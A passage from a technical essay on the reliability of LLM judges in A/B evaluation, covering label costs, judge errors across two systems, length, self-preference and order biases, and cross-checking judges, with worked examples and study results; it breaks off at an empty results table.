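To test this, Arena trained a version of AutoEval on votes up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released afterwards. Its ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. In pairwise comparisons of more than 40 models, AutoEval ranked the better model higher over 90 percent of the time when the gap was more than 10 points, and every time when it was more than 15. Neither AutoEval nor the live votes can separate models within five points of each other. These gaps are small, since a 10-point lead on Arena's scale means winning only about 51 percent of votes.

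The company was testing its own product, but the result does show that automated verdicts can rank new systems very accurately. It is weaker evidence for prompted judges, because Arena reports that its model predicts users' votes 8 to 10 percent more accurately than GPT-5 and Gemini 3 judges. Those judges had trouble choosing between strong responses to hard prompts. Arena also has to keep updating the model as users' preferences and the competing systems change, and it revises each provisional score once enough people have voted. A team with 100 labels can't train a similar model, and Arena's users aren't judging whether a reply follows that team's refund policy.

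### The cost of labels

A basic check of an LLM judge takes only a few hours of human labeling, so cost, the main objection to requiring labels, is a weak reason to skip it. At two minutes per reply, one person can label 100 replies in under three and a half hours, and those labels are enough to identify a judge that can barely tell good replies from bad.

Measuring a pass rate precisely takes more labels. Lee and colleagues estimate that about 200 are enough for a Rogan-Gladen interval less than 10 points wide, for a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. But their example assumes that the judge passes 30 percent of replies, which for this judge means that none are good, and they cut off the part of the interval below zero. If the judge passes 70 percent, the same formula gives about 540 labels. Cheaper labellers don't necessarily help. Dorner and colleagues point out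 that crowdworkers who often disagree with experts are biased judges too, so their labels need the same kind of correction.

To check that a model update hasn't made a system worse, *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) proposes having people label only the cases where the old and new models' outputs differ, since identical outputs have the same quality. An LLM judge can help choose which of these cases to label, as long as it makes each choice before anyone sees the label and gives every case some minimum chance of selection. With these safeguards, a bad judge can waste labels but can't invalidate the result. The method saves a lot of labeling on tasks such as sorting support tickets into categories, where the two versions usually agree, but much less on free-form replies, where they rarely produce the same words.

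The objection is strongest for small improvements. Suppose a team wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the pass rate from 50 to 55 percent. With labels alone and separate replies for each version, it needs about 1,560 labels per version. PPI++ with a judge as good as the one in the worked example would reduce this to about 960 per version, or some 64 hours of labelling in total. Few teams could do that for every change to a prompt. To detect small differences in the pass rate, teams have to reuse old labels or rely on the judge making the same errors on both versions.

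## Do a judge's errors cancel when two systems are compared?

When a developer subtracts one system's pass rate from another's, part of the judge's error always cancels. The rest cancels only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both systems. For systems A and B, the pass-rate formula gives this difference between the observed scores:

p_B − p_A = J_A(θ_B − θ_A) + θ_B(J_B − J_A) − (q0_B − q0_A)

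The true difference is θ_B − θ_A, and multiplying it by J_A shrinks it. The terms after this product are zero when the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both systems.

### Two worked cases

The judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 has a J of 0.6. It gives a support bot with a true pass rate of 70 percent a score of 72 percent. When a new prompt raises the true rate to 75 percent, the judge's score rises to 75 percent. The judge overstated the old version by two points and the new one by none, so a five-point gain looks like three. The measured change is in the right direction, but detecting it takes about 2.7 times as many test cases as detecting the true gain would with a perfect judge.

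Now suppose the new prompt lowers the bot's true rate to 65 percent but also makes its wrong replies sound more authoritative. The judge still passes 90 percent of good replies, but its specificity on the new version falls to 0.5. The new version scores 76 percent against the old one's 72, so a five-point loss looks like a four-point gain. In the formula, the true loss contributes −3 points, the change in J −13 and the change in specificity +20.

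The terms that cause the trouble are easier to read in another form:

θ_B × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − θ_B) × (change in specificity)

The effect of a change in the judge's sensitivity is proportional to the share of good outputs, and the effect of a change in specificity is proportional to the share of bad ones. When the systems are close, small changes can mislead. If the true rate falls from 70 to 68 percent, a four-point drop in specificity hides the loss. If a mature bot falls from 95 to 93 percent, specificity would have to drop by about 17 points to hide the loss, because so few replies are bad, but a 1.3-point rise in sensitivity would be enough.

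In an example from Schultzberg's *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a judge that is three points less sensitive to one version turns a true gain of two points into an apparent loss of a quarter of a point. Epidemiologists have studied the same problem since the 1950s in medical tests whose accuracy differs between groups of patients.

### A real lead that two judges reversed

Fiedler tested how often this happens with real judges. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers, so he could calculate each model's true accuracy. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct option. The table shows Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

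| Subject | True lead | According to Mistral Large | According to Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −3.8 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | −4.0 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +1.2 |

Five of the eight comparisons favour the wrong model. In biology and mathematics, all four confidence intervals exclude zero, so a developer who ran a significance test would have reported a clear win for Qwen. The two accurate results came about only because the judge happened to misjudge both models by similar amounts. Mistral Large overrated both models' law answers, and Gemma 4 underrated both models' engineering answers.

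The biology result comes mostly from the difference in sensitivity. Mistral Large passed 99 percent of Qwen's correct answers but only 75 percent of Gemma 3's. With the error rates that Fiedler measured on a separate third of the questions, the formula predicts a deficit of 15.6 points for Gemma 3. Its true lead contributes +1.8 points, the difference in sensitivity subtracts 18.5 and specificity adds 1.1. The deficit in the judge's scores was 12.7 points, not far from the prediction.

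Gemma 4 also passed 75 percent of Gemma 3's correct biology answers, even though the two models are related, so favouritism towards related models can't explain the reversal. The way Gemma 3 wrote up its biology reasoning may have led both judges to reject correct answers. The judges' agreement is weak evidence that they were right, because different judges tend to disagree with people on the same pairs, as Han and Kim found with chatbot answers.

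Correcting the scores helped only when the labels came from both models. The Rogan-Gladen correction, using error rates measured on Qwen alone, increased Gemma 3's apparent deficit in biology to 33 points with one judge and 22 with the other. PPI++, using labels for both models, restored the right order but exaggerated Gemma 3's lead to between 13 and 15 points.

Fiedler's simulations show the same mechanism under milder conditions. He kept system B five points better than system A and varied the judge's J and how much it differed between the systems. The raw difference was always biased, though only slightly for the best judges. When J is 0.3 for both systems, a five-point lead is measured as 1.5 points. When J was 0.3 for A and 0.6 for B, correcting both scores with one system's error rates gave a worse estimate than not correcting them.

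The simulated judges had equal sensitivity and specificity, which makes the problem less severe. The extra terms in the formula then reduce to (J_B − J_A)(θ_B − 0.5), which is zero when system B is right half the time. The real judges were much less balanced. On Qwen's biology answers, for example, Mistral Large had a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.40.

### What J can and can't warn of

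Fiedler checks that J is reasonably high and, for comparisons, adds a check that it is about the same for both systems. When J is low, the true difference shrinks so much in the judge's results that even a slight mismatch in error rates between the systems outweighs it. A large gap in J means the judge tells good outputs from bad much better for one system than for the other.

Both checks gave clear warning in biology. Mistral Large's J was only 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers but 0.38 on Qwen's, and the confidence interval for the difference was well away from zero. In mathematics the checks gave little warning, even though both judges reported a loss that didn't exist. J was between 0.40 and 0.67, and the intervals for the difference included zero for both judges. Fiedler therefore treats a small difference in J as necessary but not sufficient for trusting that a judge has the same error rates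 on both systems.

Comparing J can also miss a judge's bias towards one system. Suppose a judge is more lenient with system B, with sensitivity ten points higher and specificity ten points lower than on system A. J is the same for both systems because the two changes cancel when added, but both changes raise B's score, by ten points in total. Something similar happened in engineering, where Mistral Large's sensitivity was about 5 points higher for Gemma 3 than for Qwen and its specificity was 16 points lower. The interval for the difference in J included zero, but both changes favoured Gemma 3, and its lead grew from 1.2 points to 9.3. A developer should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, as well as J.

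### Length and style

A judge's error rates differ between two systems when the judge is influenced by something other than quality, most obviously length, and one system's replies have more of it. If a new prompt asks for thorough explanations, wrong replies may include more supporting detail, and a judge that favors detail will pass more of them.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* They controlled the quality of each answer by assembling it from true and false statements, then gave some answers extra clauses that sounded authoritative but added no content. GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborated version in every pair with equal content. It penalized answers padded with obvious filler, so its bias was toward the appearance of substance rather than length itself. Across 15 judges, the bias toward elaboration was strong in several cheap models and absent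 in the most capable ones.

A common remedy is to add a length term to the Bradley-Terry model, estimate how much the judge favors long answers, and subtract that effect. Xu and colleagues prove that the effect can't be estimated from pairwise verdicts alone. Suppose a system that writes long answers beats one that writes short answers three times out of four, so it appears three times as strong. The same verdicts would be expected if the first system were three times as strong and the judge ignored length, if the systems were equally strong and the judge's length bias tripled the first one's apparent strength, or if the first system were half as strong and the bias multiplied its apparent strength by six.

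More comparisons don't help, even with many more systems, because each new system brings its own unknown quality. In the general model, the log-odds that a judge prefers answer a to answer b are:

(θ_a − θ_b) + c(x_a − x_b) + κ

Here θ is an answer's quality on a log scale, x marks whether the answer is elaborated, c is how much the judge favors elaboration, and κ is how much it favors the answer shown first. The predictions stay the same if we add any amount to the quality of every elaborated answer and subtract the same amount from c. Xu and colleagues found that all values of c fitted equally well in 48 sets of real verdicts, even with 26 times as many comparisons. κ doesn't have this problem, because a developer can show the judge the same two answers in both orders.

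Software that fits the model will still produce a "corrected" ranking by assuming that quality and length are unrelated. The correction helped in the controlled test, where that assumption was true. Llama 3.1 8B's raw verdicts identified half of the five best answers out of 30, and its corrected verdicts identified 82 percent. But when better answers also tend to be longer, the correction removes real differences in quality. In simulations, it began to do harm once the correlation between quality and length passed a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up.

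Longer answers are often better. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) collected human scores for 5,364 answers from nine models and had the same models act as judges. Both the judges and the people gave longer answers higher scores, and the association between length and the judges' scores practically disappeared once the researchers accounted for the human scores. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that every point a long answer gains is due to bias. This result is compatible with GPT-4o-mini's preference for elaboration, since Xu and colleagues deliberately separated length from content.

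Two kinds of evidence can help separate the quality of answers from the judge's taste. The first is a small set of trusted labels, which can show whether a length correction makes the ranking more accurate. With at least ten labelled items, Xu and colleagues' test never switched on a harmful correction in 6,000 simulated decisions, but those decisions were not independent, so the true error rate could be as high as 6 percent. The second is the judge's response to the same content written at two lengths, since the two versions differ only in presentation.

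A team testing a wordier prompt can use this idea without human labels. It can take a sample of the old prompt's replies, rewrite them at the new prompt's length without adding information, and have the judge compare each reply with its rewrite. If the longer rewrites win 60 percent of the time, a 60 percent win rate for the new prompt is no evidence of an improvement. The test depends on the rewrites adding no information, so someone should read a few to check.

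### How much self-preference is real

A judge related to one of the systems may also treat that system's outputs differently. Researchers agree that many models pick their own answers more often than they should, but disagree about how much of this happens because the models wrote them.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) questions how much judges favour their own answers. Earlier studies looked at questions a judge had answered badly and counted how often it still preferred its own answer to a better one. Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's bad answer with another model's bad answer to the same question. The judges chose the bad answer nearly as often when it wasn't theirs. This tendency accounted for 89.6 percent of the self-preference in four earlier experiments, and only about half of the individual results remained statistically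 significant.

That percentage partly reflects how the earlier studies counted. A judge that guesses on questions it can't answer will pick its own bad answer about half the time, and those studies counted every such pick as self-preference. After accounting for guessing, some models still show a large bias, though not always toward their own answers. On MMLU questions, Qwen 2.5 72B was 19 percentage points more likely to choose its own wrong answer than another model's. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4 was 18 points less likely to choose its own inferior summary than someone else's.

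Other methods also find a real effect. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) compared judges from four families of open models on the same candidates' answers. They first showed that a common measure of family preference mostly tracks how good each family's answers are (a correlation of 0.95). To remove that problem, they held the candidate fixed and changed the judge. Judges from all four families favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Accounting for how predictable the judge found the text reduced the estimated effect by 61 percent, though they don't claim that predictability is the cause.

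Spiliopoulou and colleagues instead used human scores as the measure of quality. They estimated how high each judge tended to score overall and how closely it followed the human scores, then looked for a bonus for its own answers or those of related models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave both kinds of bonus. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The bonuses were small, but comparable to the 0.02 gap between GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

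Newer models also differ in whether they favour their own answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other judges had scored almost equally. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed no clear preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both presentation orders 74 percent of the time, whereas it chose a given answer in both orders 43 percent of the time when neither was its own. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 19 and 42 percent.

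Yang and colleagues intended the comparison with other models' answers to remove the effect of general style preferences, but it can't fully do so. A judge that favors bulleted lists and also writes them will choose its own answers more often than average, even if it can't identify them as its own. The same objection applies to most studies of self-preference, since a model's outputs share its style.

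For a developer, the size of this bias matters more than its cause. Whether a judge recognises its own writing or just favours the style, it scores the related system higher or lower than users would. These studies suggest that the difference is often a few points and occasionally much more, and that developers can't assume its direction. A lead of a few points for a GPT-based system over a Claude-based one is therefore weak evidence that it is better if the judge belongs to either family.

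### Stronger systems make more convincing mistakes

A judge's error rates can also differ between two systems because one is more capable. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) studied 35 versions of a coding agent on 250 real software problems. Running the projects' tests showed whether each proposed fix worked. Three judges saw only the problem and the fix, and their prompts and models stayed the same throughout.

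The judges accepted many fixes that failed the tests, and the rate varied widely between agents. GPT-6 Sol, the strictest of the three judges, accepted from 2 percent of one agent's failed fixes to 69 percent of another's. On the same problems, the judges accepted failed fixes from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. Li found the same pattern in eight versions of another coding agent. Better agents seem to write wrong fixes that look right, though the study doesn't establish why.

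Li then compared 20 pairs of older and newer versions. In 32 of the 60 combinations of judge and pair, the judge's error rates differed enough between the two versions to distort the comparison detectably. The distortion added an average of 6.8 points to the newer version's apparent gain. But imperfect judging also shrinks true gains, here by about four points on average, so the net overstatement was 2.8 points. The two errors partly offset each other because the newer versions were usually better.

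This limited the effect of these errors on actual decisions. In eight of the 60 combinations, a judge declared a clear improvement where the tests were inconclusive, and in three it missed an improvement that the tests had detected. The tests showed no significant decline in any of the 20 upgrades, so no judge had the chance to mistake a significant decline for a significant improvement. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a judge would catch a bad upgrade.

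A smaller test of customer-service agents was less reassuring. One judge reversed a nine-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it penalised a procedural habit that did not affect the benchmark's scores. A company might well care about that habit, in which case the benchmark would be measuring the wrong thing. Either way, using the same judge for both systems did not make its verdict match the standard the comparison was meant to use.

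### Are two prompts on one model safer?

A judge's errors should cancel better between two prompts than between two models. When both prompts run on the same model, any favouritism the judge shows towards that model should affect both versions about equally. The two versions also have the same underlying ability, which should reduce the difference in how convincing their mistakes are. Schultzberg suggests, without testing it, that swapping models may make a judge's accuracy differ between versions, while adjusting a prompt may not.

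The argument that errors cancel is weaker for length and style, because a new prompt often changes both. An instruction to be warmer, add headings or explain every step alters the features that judges respond to, sometimes more than a change of model would. An instruction that corrects one fact in a returns policy probably doesn't. So even when the model stays the same, whether the comparison is safe depends on what the prompt changes.

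No published study appears to have used human labels to measure whether a judge's sensitivity and specificity differ between two ordinary prompt variants of the same product. Li's 20 pairs don't fill this gap, because most were model upgrades and only two kept the same model and changed the software around it.

The closest test is in Crayton's *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026). Six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, under six prompt conditions. Some prompts asked the model to reconsider its answer, and others insisted that the invented thing was real. An automatic scorer flagged responses that made unsupported claims, using rules for clear cases and an LLM judge for ambiguous ones. Crayton compared the scorer's verdicts with those of a separate model, Mistral Large 3.

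Over a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer agreed with Mistral 92 percent of the time. But it wrongly flagged 3 percent of sound responses under one prompt and 33 percent under another. Each prompt had only 20 to 38 sound responses, so this variation could have been due to chance. A better judge may also reduce the variation. When Claude Sonnet 5 scored the same responses, it wrongly flagged 0 to 11 percent of the sound ones, depending on the prompt.

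Crayton then tested the differences themselves on 300 matched cases, each pairing one model with one question. A prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge seemed to produce 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral request to reconsider. Based on Mistral's judgments, the increase was 2.3 points, indistinguishable from zero. A more forceful prompt seemed to add 11.3 points, compared with 7.0 based on Mistral's judgments. In a third comparison, the two methods almost agreed, at −16.3 and −16.7 points.

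None of the three differences changed sign, which gives some support for trusting controlled comparisons. But the scorer made one negligible effect look substantial, which is the mistake a team is most likely to make when it tries many small prompt changes. The evidence is also indirect, because the prompts were follow-up messages in a conversation rather than competing instructions for a product, and the reference was another LLM with its own errors.

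Crayton estimates that a proper check would need about 292 sound responses per prompt to detect a ten-point difference in how often the scorer wrongly flags them. The same calculation applies roughly to bad replies that a judge wrongly passes. If 30 percent of a support bot's replies are bad, finding 292 bad ones means labelling about 970 replies for each version.

Checking the score difference directly takes fewer labels. People mark both versions' replies to the same questions, and the developer compares the gap between the versions in the human marks with the gap in the judge's. Even so, Crayton's 300 matched cases were enough to measure the scorer's error in the first comparison only to within about six points. Marking 300 pairs of replies by hand would take about 20 hours at two minutes per reply. That check could reveal a judge whose gap was far from the human one, but it couldn't confirm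 that a two-point improvement was real.

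## Does judging in both orders remove the order effect?

Judging each pair in both orders stops the order effect from favoring either system overall. It doesn't make the verdict on any single pair reliable, and it doesn't reduce biases that come from the outputs, such as a preference for longer answers.

### Combining the two verdicts

To compare two support prompts, A and B, a developer collects both replies to each customer message. The judge sees A's reply first and B's second, and picks a winner. In a separate call, it sees the same replies in the opposite order. The developer then has two verdicts per message and can combine them in several ways:

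- **Average them.** A reply gets one point for winning in both orders and half a point for winning in one.
- **Require agreement.** A reply wins only if the judge picks it both times, and a conflict counts as a tie.
- **Send conflicts to a person.** The judge's verdict stands if it is the same in both orders, and a person decides the other pairs.

Averaging and requiring agreement give the same overall win rate if each tie counts as half a win for both sides, but different results if the developer drops the ties. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), which picks the best of several candidate solutions, lets the judge state no preference but chooses the winner at random if the two orders disagree. Choosing at random gives the same expected win rate as counting the conflict as half a win for each side, but it adds noise.

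If a person reviews only the pairs on which the judge gave different verdicts in the two orders, the judge's consistent verdicts go unchecked, and the person's labels can't be used to estimate how often those verdicts are wrong.

Judging each pair once, in random order, takes half as many calls as judging it in both orders, and Commey's sample code does this. If test questions are plentiful, a developer who can make 200 judge calls does at least as well by judging 200 questions once, half in each order, as by judging 100 questions twice. Judging twice makes more sense when questions are scarce, or when the developer wants to know which verdicts depend on the order.

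### A worked example

Suppose the chance that the judge picks A depends on q, the quality gap it perceives between the replies, and b, its preference for whichever reply comes first:

P(A wins when shown first) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q + b))

P(A wins when shown second) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q − b))

Suppose A is slightly better (q = 0.2) and the order effect is much larger (b = 0.8). A then wins 73 percent of the time when shown first and 35 percent when shown second, an average of 54 percent. Without an order effect, it would win 55 percent. The order effect therefore still moves the average slightly towards 50 percent, but in this model it can never make the worse reply win more often overall.

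If A is the new version and the developer always shows it second, A wins only 35 percent of comparisons, so a real improvement looks like a clear regression. A would have to be good enough to win 69 percent of comparisons under an unbiased judge just to win half of them when shown second.

The agreement rule gives these results if the two verdicts are independent:

| Outcome | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
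| A wins in both orders | 26% |
| B wins in both orders | 17% |
| The verdicts conflict | 57% |

A wins 60 percent of the pairs with consistent verdicts. The order effect cancels exactly in this figure because the odds of A winning twice rather than B winning twice are e^(q + b) × e^(q − b) = e^(2q), which doesn't contain b. The figure is higher than 55 percent because winning twice is a stricter test than winning once, so the developer shouldn't report it as an ordinary win rate.

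However, more than half the pairs become ties. If the developer sends these pairs to a person instead of counting them as ties, a test with 300 questions produces about 170 pairs to review, or nearly six hours of work at two minutes each. The developer would also need about 460 pairs, each judged in both orders, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a lead as small as A's.

The exact cancellation depends on the verdicts being independent. Suppose instead that the judge always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and that A wins 73 percent of the time in one order and 35 percent in the other because the quality gap varies from question to question. A wins both orders on 35 percent of pairs, B wins both on 27 percent, and the verdicts conflict on the other 38 percent. A's share of the consistent verdicts is 57 percent, a figure the order effect has changed by removing the closest pairs.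 A's average win rate across the two orders is still 54 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the order effect is equally strong on every pair. If it isn't, the pairs where position affects the verdict most are the most likely to become ties. If those are the pairs with long replies, and the new prompt mainly improves long replies, dropping the ties would hide much of the improvement.

### How large the effect is in practice

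*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar model, with ties allowed, to estimate a judge's order effect from its verdicts. In the worked example, the log-odds that A wins are 1.0 when A is shown first and −0.6 when it is shown second. The quality gap is half the sum, 0.2, and the order effect is half the difference, 0.8. A developer who used only the first order would know that the quality gap and the order effect add up to 1.0, but not how large each one is.

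Three judges compared 1,000 pairs of news summaries at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output least random. On the scale of the worked example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had an order effect of about 0.2, too small to distinguish from zero. GPT-4o-mini favored the second summary by about 1.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 by about 4.7. Haiku chose the second summary in both orders on 794 pairs and the first in both orders on one, so a system always shown second would have won at least 79 percent of these comparisons.

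Judging in both orders doesn't make a judge with a very large order effect useful. With an order effect of 4.7, averaging the two orders turns system A's true 55 percent win rate into 50.2 percent, and only about 2 percent of pairs get the same verdict in both orders. The comparison is fair, but it gives the developer almost no information about which system is better, so the developer needs a different judge.

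Whether a judge favors the first or second answer can depend on the layout of its prompt. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), Zarei, Chang and colleagues had four models summarize 200 science articles from the Guardian and edited the summaries to similar lengths. Four judges then compared every pair of summaries in both orders, which gave 1,200 swapped pairs per judge. Half the tests put the article before the summaries and half put it after them.

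When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the summaries reversed their verdicts on 24 percent (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53 percent (DeepSeek-V3.1) of pairs. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, they favored the summary next to the article. With the article at the top, DeepSeek chose the summary in first position both times on 52 percent of pairs and the one in second position both times on 1 percent. With the article at the bottom, it chose the first position both times on 7 percent and the second on 26 percent. Because the order effect can change with the layout, a developer who rearranges the prompt has to measure it again.

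Order matters more when the outputs are similar. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAGE, a test with 650 questions and six answers to each. Thirteen judges compared all 15 pairs of answers per question in both orders. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy version, while a single model wrote all six in the hard version, which is closer to a developer comparing two prompts.

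The most consistent judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave inconsistent verdicts on 7 percent of easy pairs and 25 percent of hard ones. GPT-4o-mini did so on 16 and 50 percent. People were inconsistent on 14.5 and 33 percent in a smaller sample. Feng and colleagues compared each model only with itself but gave the two orders to different people, so the human figures include disagreement between people.

### Letting the judge call a tie

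A judge that must pick between two equally good replies may choose by position, so an obvious remedy is to let it answer "equal". This also gives the developer more information. Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices can't show how many pairs are really ties. For instance, a 60–40 split could occur with no ties, or with half the pairs tied and the rest split 30–20.

In the Guardian study, outright reversals became less common in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout when judges could answer "equal". But the judges often answered "equal" in one order and picked a winner in the other, and total disagreement between the two orders rose in six of the eight combinations. With the article at the top, GPT-5-mini's reversals fell from 27 to 13 percent of pairs, but it called a tie in only one order on another 26 percent. DeepSeek almost never answered "equal", yet its reversals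 in the same layout rose from 53 to 70 percent.

The "equal" option worked better when the judge first wrote a separate analysis of each summary, covering accuracy, informativeness, coherence and fluency, and then compared the two summaries on each criterion. Together, the analysis and the option cut total disagreement by 44 to 65 percent in all eight combinations, relative to judging the same criteria with neither.

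Much of that consistency came from ties. The judges answered "equal" in both orders on 51 to 67 percent of the comparisons and picked the same winner in both on only 9 to 29 percent. When GPT-4o-mini picked a winner both times, it contradicted itself in 42 to 51 percent of cases, about as often as if it had picked at random. Zarei and colleagues had no human labels, so they couldn't check whether the remaining verdicts were more accurate.

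Soumik tested the agreement rule against human labels. On MT-Bench, its effect varied by model. On adversarial pairs from LLMBar, which match a correct answer with a worse one that has more surface appeal, the rule lowered agreement with the labels by 3 to 13 percentage points because it turned correct verdicts into ties. This matters most when you need the right verdict on each pair, since a tie still gives each side half a win in an overall win rate.

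When the two orders produce conflicting verdicts, the judge's probabilities can still show which reply it prefers. Suppose it gives A a 90 percent chance of being better when A comes first and a 45 percent chance when A comes second. The verdicts conflict, but the average is 67.5 percent, which favors A. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that averaging the probabilities before choosing a winner raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on RewardBench from 56.7 to 73.1 percent, with half credit for ties. GPT-4o, tested without a tie option, gained a point or less. The method also requires that the developer can read the judge's probabilities.

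### Separating the order effect from noise

A judge may reverse its verdict after a swap because the order changed, or because its verdicts vary even when the order stays the same. In the worked example, the verdicts conflict on 57 percent of pairs. With no order effect they would still conflict on 50 percent, because the replies are close in quality and each verdict is partly random. The conflict rate alone is therefore a poor measure of the order effect.

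A developer can distinguish noise from an order effect by sending the judge an identical prompt several times. Zarei and colleagues did this three times for 50 of their articles, with the article at the bottom of the prompt and no tie option. GPT-4o-mini changed only 1.6 percent of its verdicts between identical calls but reversed about 46 percent when the summaries swapped places, so nearly all its reversals came from the order. GPT-OSS-120b changed 15 percent of its verdicts between identical calls and reversed 21 to 26 percent after a swap, so noise could explain more than half of its reversals.

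The direction of the reversals also helps distinguish noise from a steady order effect, and checking it requires no extra judgments. Noise should make a judge pick the output shown first in both orders about as often as it picks the one shown second in both orders, while a steady order effect makes one of these results much more common than the other. On the full set of articles in that layout, GPT-OSS-120b picked the first summary both times on 11 percent of pairs and the second both times on 12 percent. GPT-4o-mini did so on 10 percent and 36 percent.

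Showing the judge the same answer in both positions is a less reliable check for an order effect. In *The Format is the Filter* (2026), a DeepSeek judge called a tie in 95.8 percent of 4,000 such comparisons but still slightly favoured the second position when the answers differed.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compare 29 pairs of good answers, 50 times per pair. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict on that pair. These differences were concentrated in a minority of pairs. The median rate per pair was 4 percent for one judge and 6 percent for the other, but one pair reached 56 percent.

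The 13.6 percent includes any order effect as well as noise, because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between trials. At temperature 0, the average fell to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. If GPT-4o-mini had reversed its verdict on a pair whenever the order changed, that pair would have had a rate of nearly 40 percent over ten shuffled trials. With an average of 2.8 percent, it could have done this on only about two of the 29 pairs. The same model reversed nearly half its verdicts on the Guardian summaries, so a judge's order effect on one task doesn't reliably predict its order effect on another.

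Repeating a comparison helps when a developer needs a dependable verdict on a particular pair or has very few test questions. In Yagubyan's data, a majority vote over 11 trials matched the 50-trial majority 95 percent of the time on average. The less stable half of the pairs needed 15 trials to match it 90 percent of the time, and even 50 weren't enough to reach 95 percent. For such pairs, calling a tie makes more sense than paying for more votes. A developer who wants an overall win rate and has more questions should usually add them, since each one averages out some of the judge's noise and makes the test more representative.

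Repeating a comparison in only one order makes the order effect worse. In the worked example, the better reply, A, loses 65 percent of single verdicts when it comes second. If the developer takes a majority vote over 25 repeats in that order, A loses about 93 percent of the time. The developer should therefore split repeats evenly between the two orders.

### What swapping can't fix

The quality gap in the worked example is the gap the judge perceives. It includes everything the judge likes or dislikes about a reply, and those preferences stay with the reply in either order. Suppose a new version is slightly worse than the old one, which contributes −0.2, but the judge likes its headings, which contributes +0.6. The perceived gap is then 0.4 in the new version's favor. With the same order effect of 0.8, the new version wins 77 percent of comparisons when shown first and 40 percent when shown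 second. Although it is worse, it wins 58 percent of comparisons when both orders are used equally.

Self-preference, a preference for length and a weakness for convincing mistakes also stay with an output when its position changes, so judging in both orders doesn't remove them. In the Guardian study, the longer summary won 74 percent of decided comparisons before the researchers equalized the lengths and 57 percent afterwards, a drop that changing the order of the summaries can't produce.

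A judge can be consistent across both orders without being accurate, for example by always picking the longer reply. Frequent reversals are still a reason to doubt a judge. Across the 13 judges in SAGE, the less consistent ones made more errors on two benchmarks with known answers, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.89. Those judges differed widely in ability, which may explain both their errors and their inconsistency.

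*DIAL* (2026) treats the order effect and the judges' disagreement with people as separate problems. It estimates the order effect from the judges' verdicts, then uses a limited number of human comparisons to estimate what people prefer.

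## Can a second judge stand in for human labels?

A second judge can reveal that a comparison has gone wrong, but its agreement is only weak evidence that the result is right. Even so, developers without human labels often repeat a comparison with a model from another company and accept the result if both judges pick the same system.

The practitioner's post *The Judge That Agreed With Itself Across A and B* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes a case that makes this habit attractive. A team compares two prompt variants using a judge from the company that makes its product's model, and the judge clearly prefers variant A. The team releases A, but customer satisfaction falls and refund requests rise. When someone reruns the test with a judge from a different model family, that judge prefers variant B.

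The more two judges' mistakes overlap, the more often they agree, but the weaker their agreement is as evidence that they are right. Suppose each judge picks the wrong system in 20 percent of comparisons. If their mistakes are independent, they agree 68 percent of the time, and about 6 percent of their shared conclusions are wrong. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.4, they agree 81 percent of the time, and about 13 percent of their shared conclusions are wrong. If they always make the same mistakes, they always agree, and 20 percent of their shared conclusions are wrong, the same error rate as one judge alone.

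### Five judges and 4,000 user votes

In November 2026 Han and Kim published a direct test of the habit. They used 4,000 "battles", each a pair of Arena replies with one user's vote, covering nine systems and 33 of the 36 possible pairings. They preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses, the judge prompt and the analysis code before collecting the verdicts.

Five judges assessed every battle in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. Three were cheap models from different companies: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Han and Kim used these three to test whether adding a judge from a second company helps. The other two, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, are larger Anthropic models.

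| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
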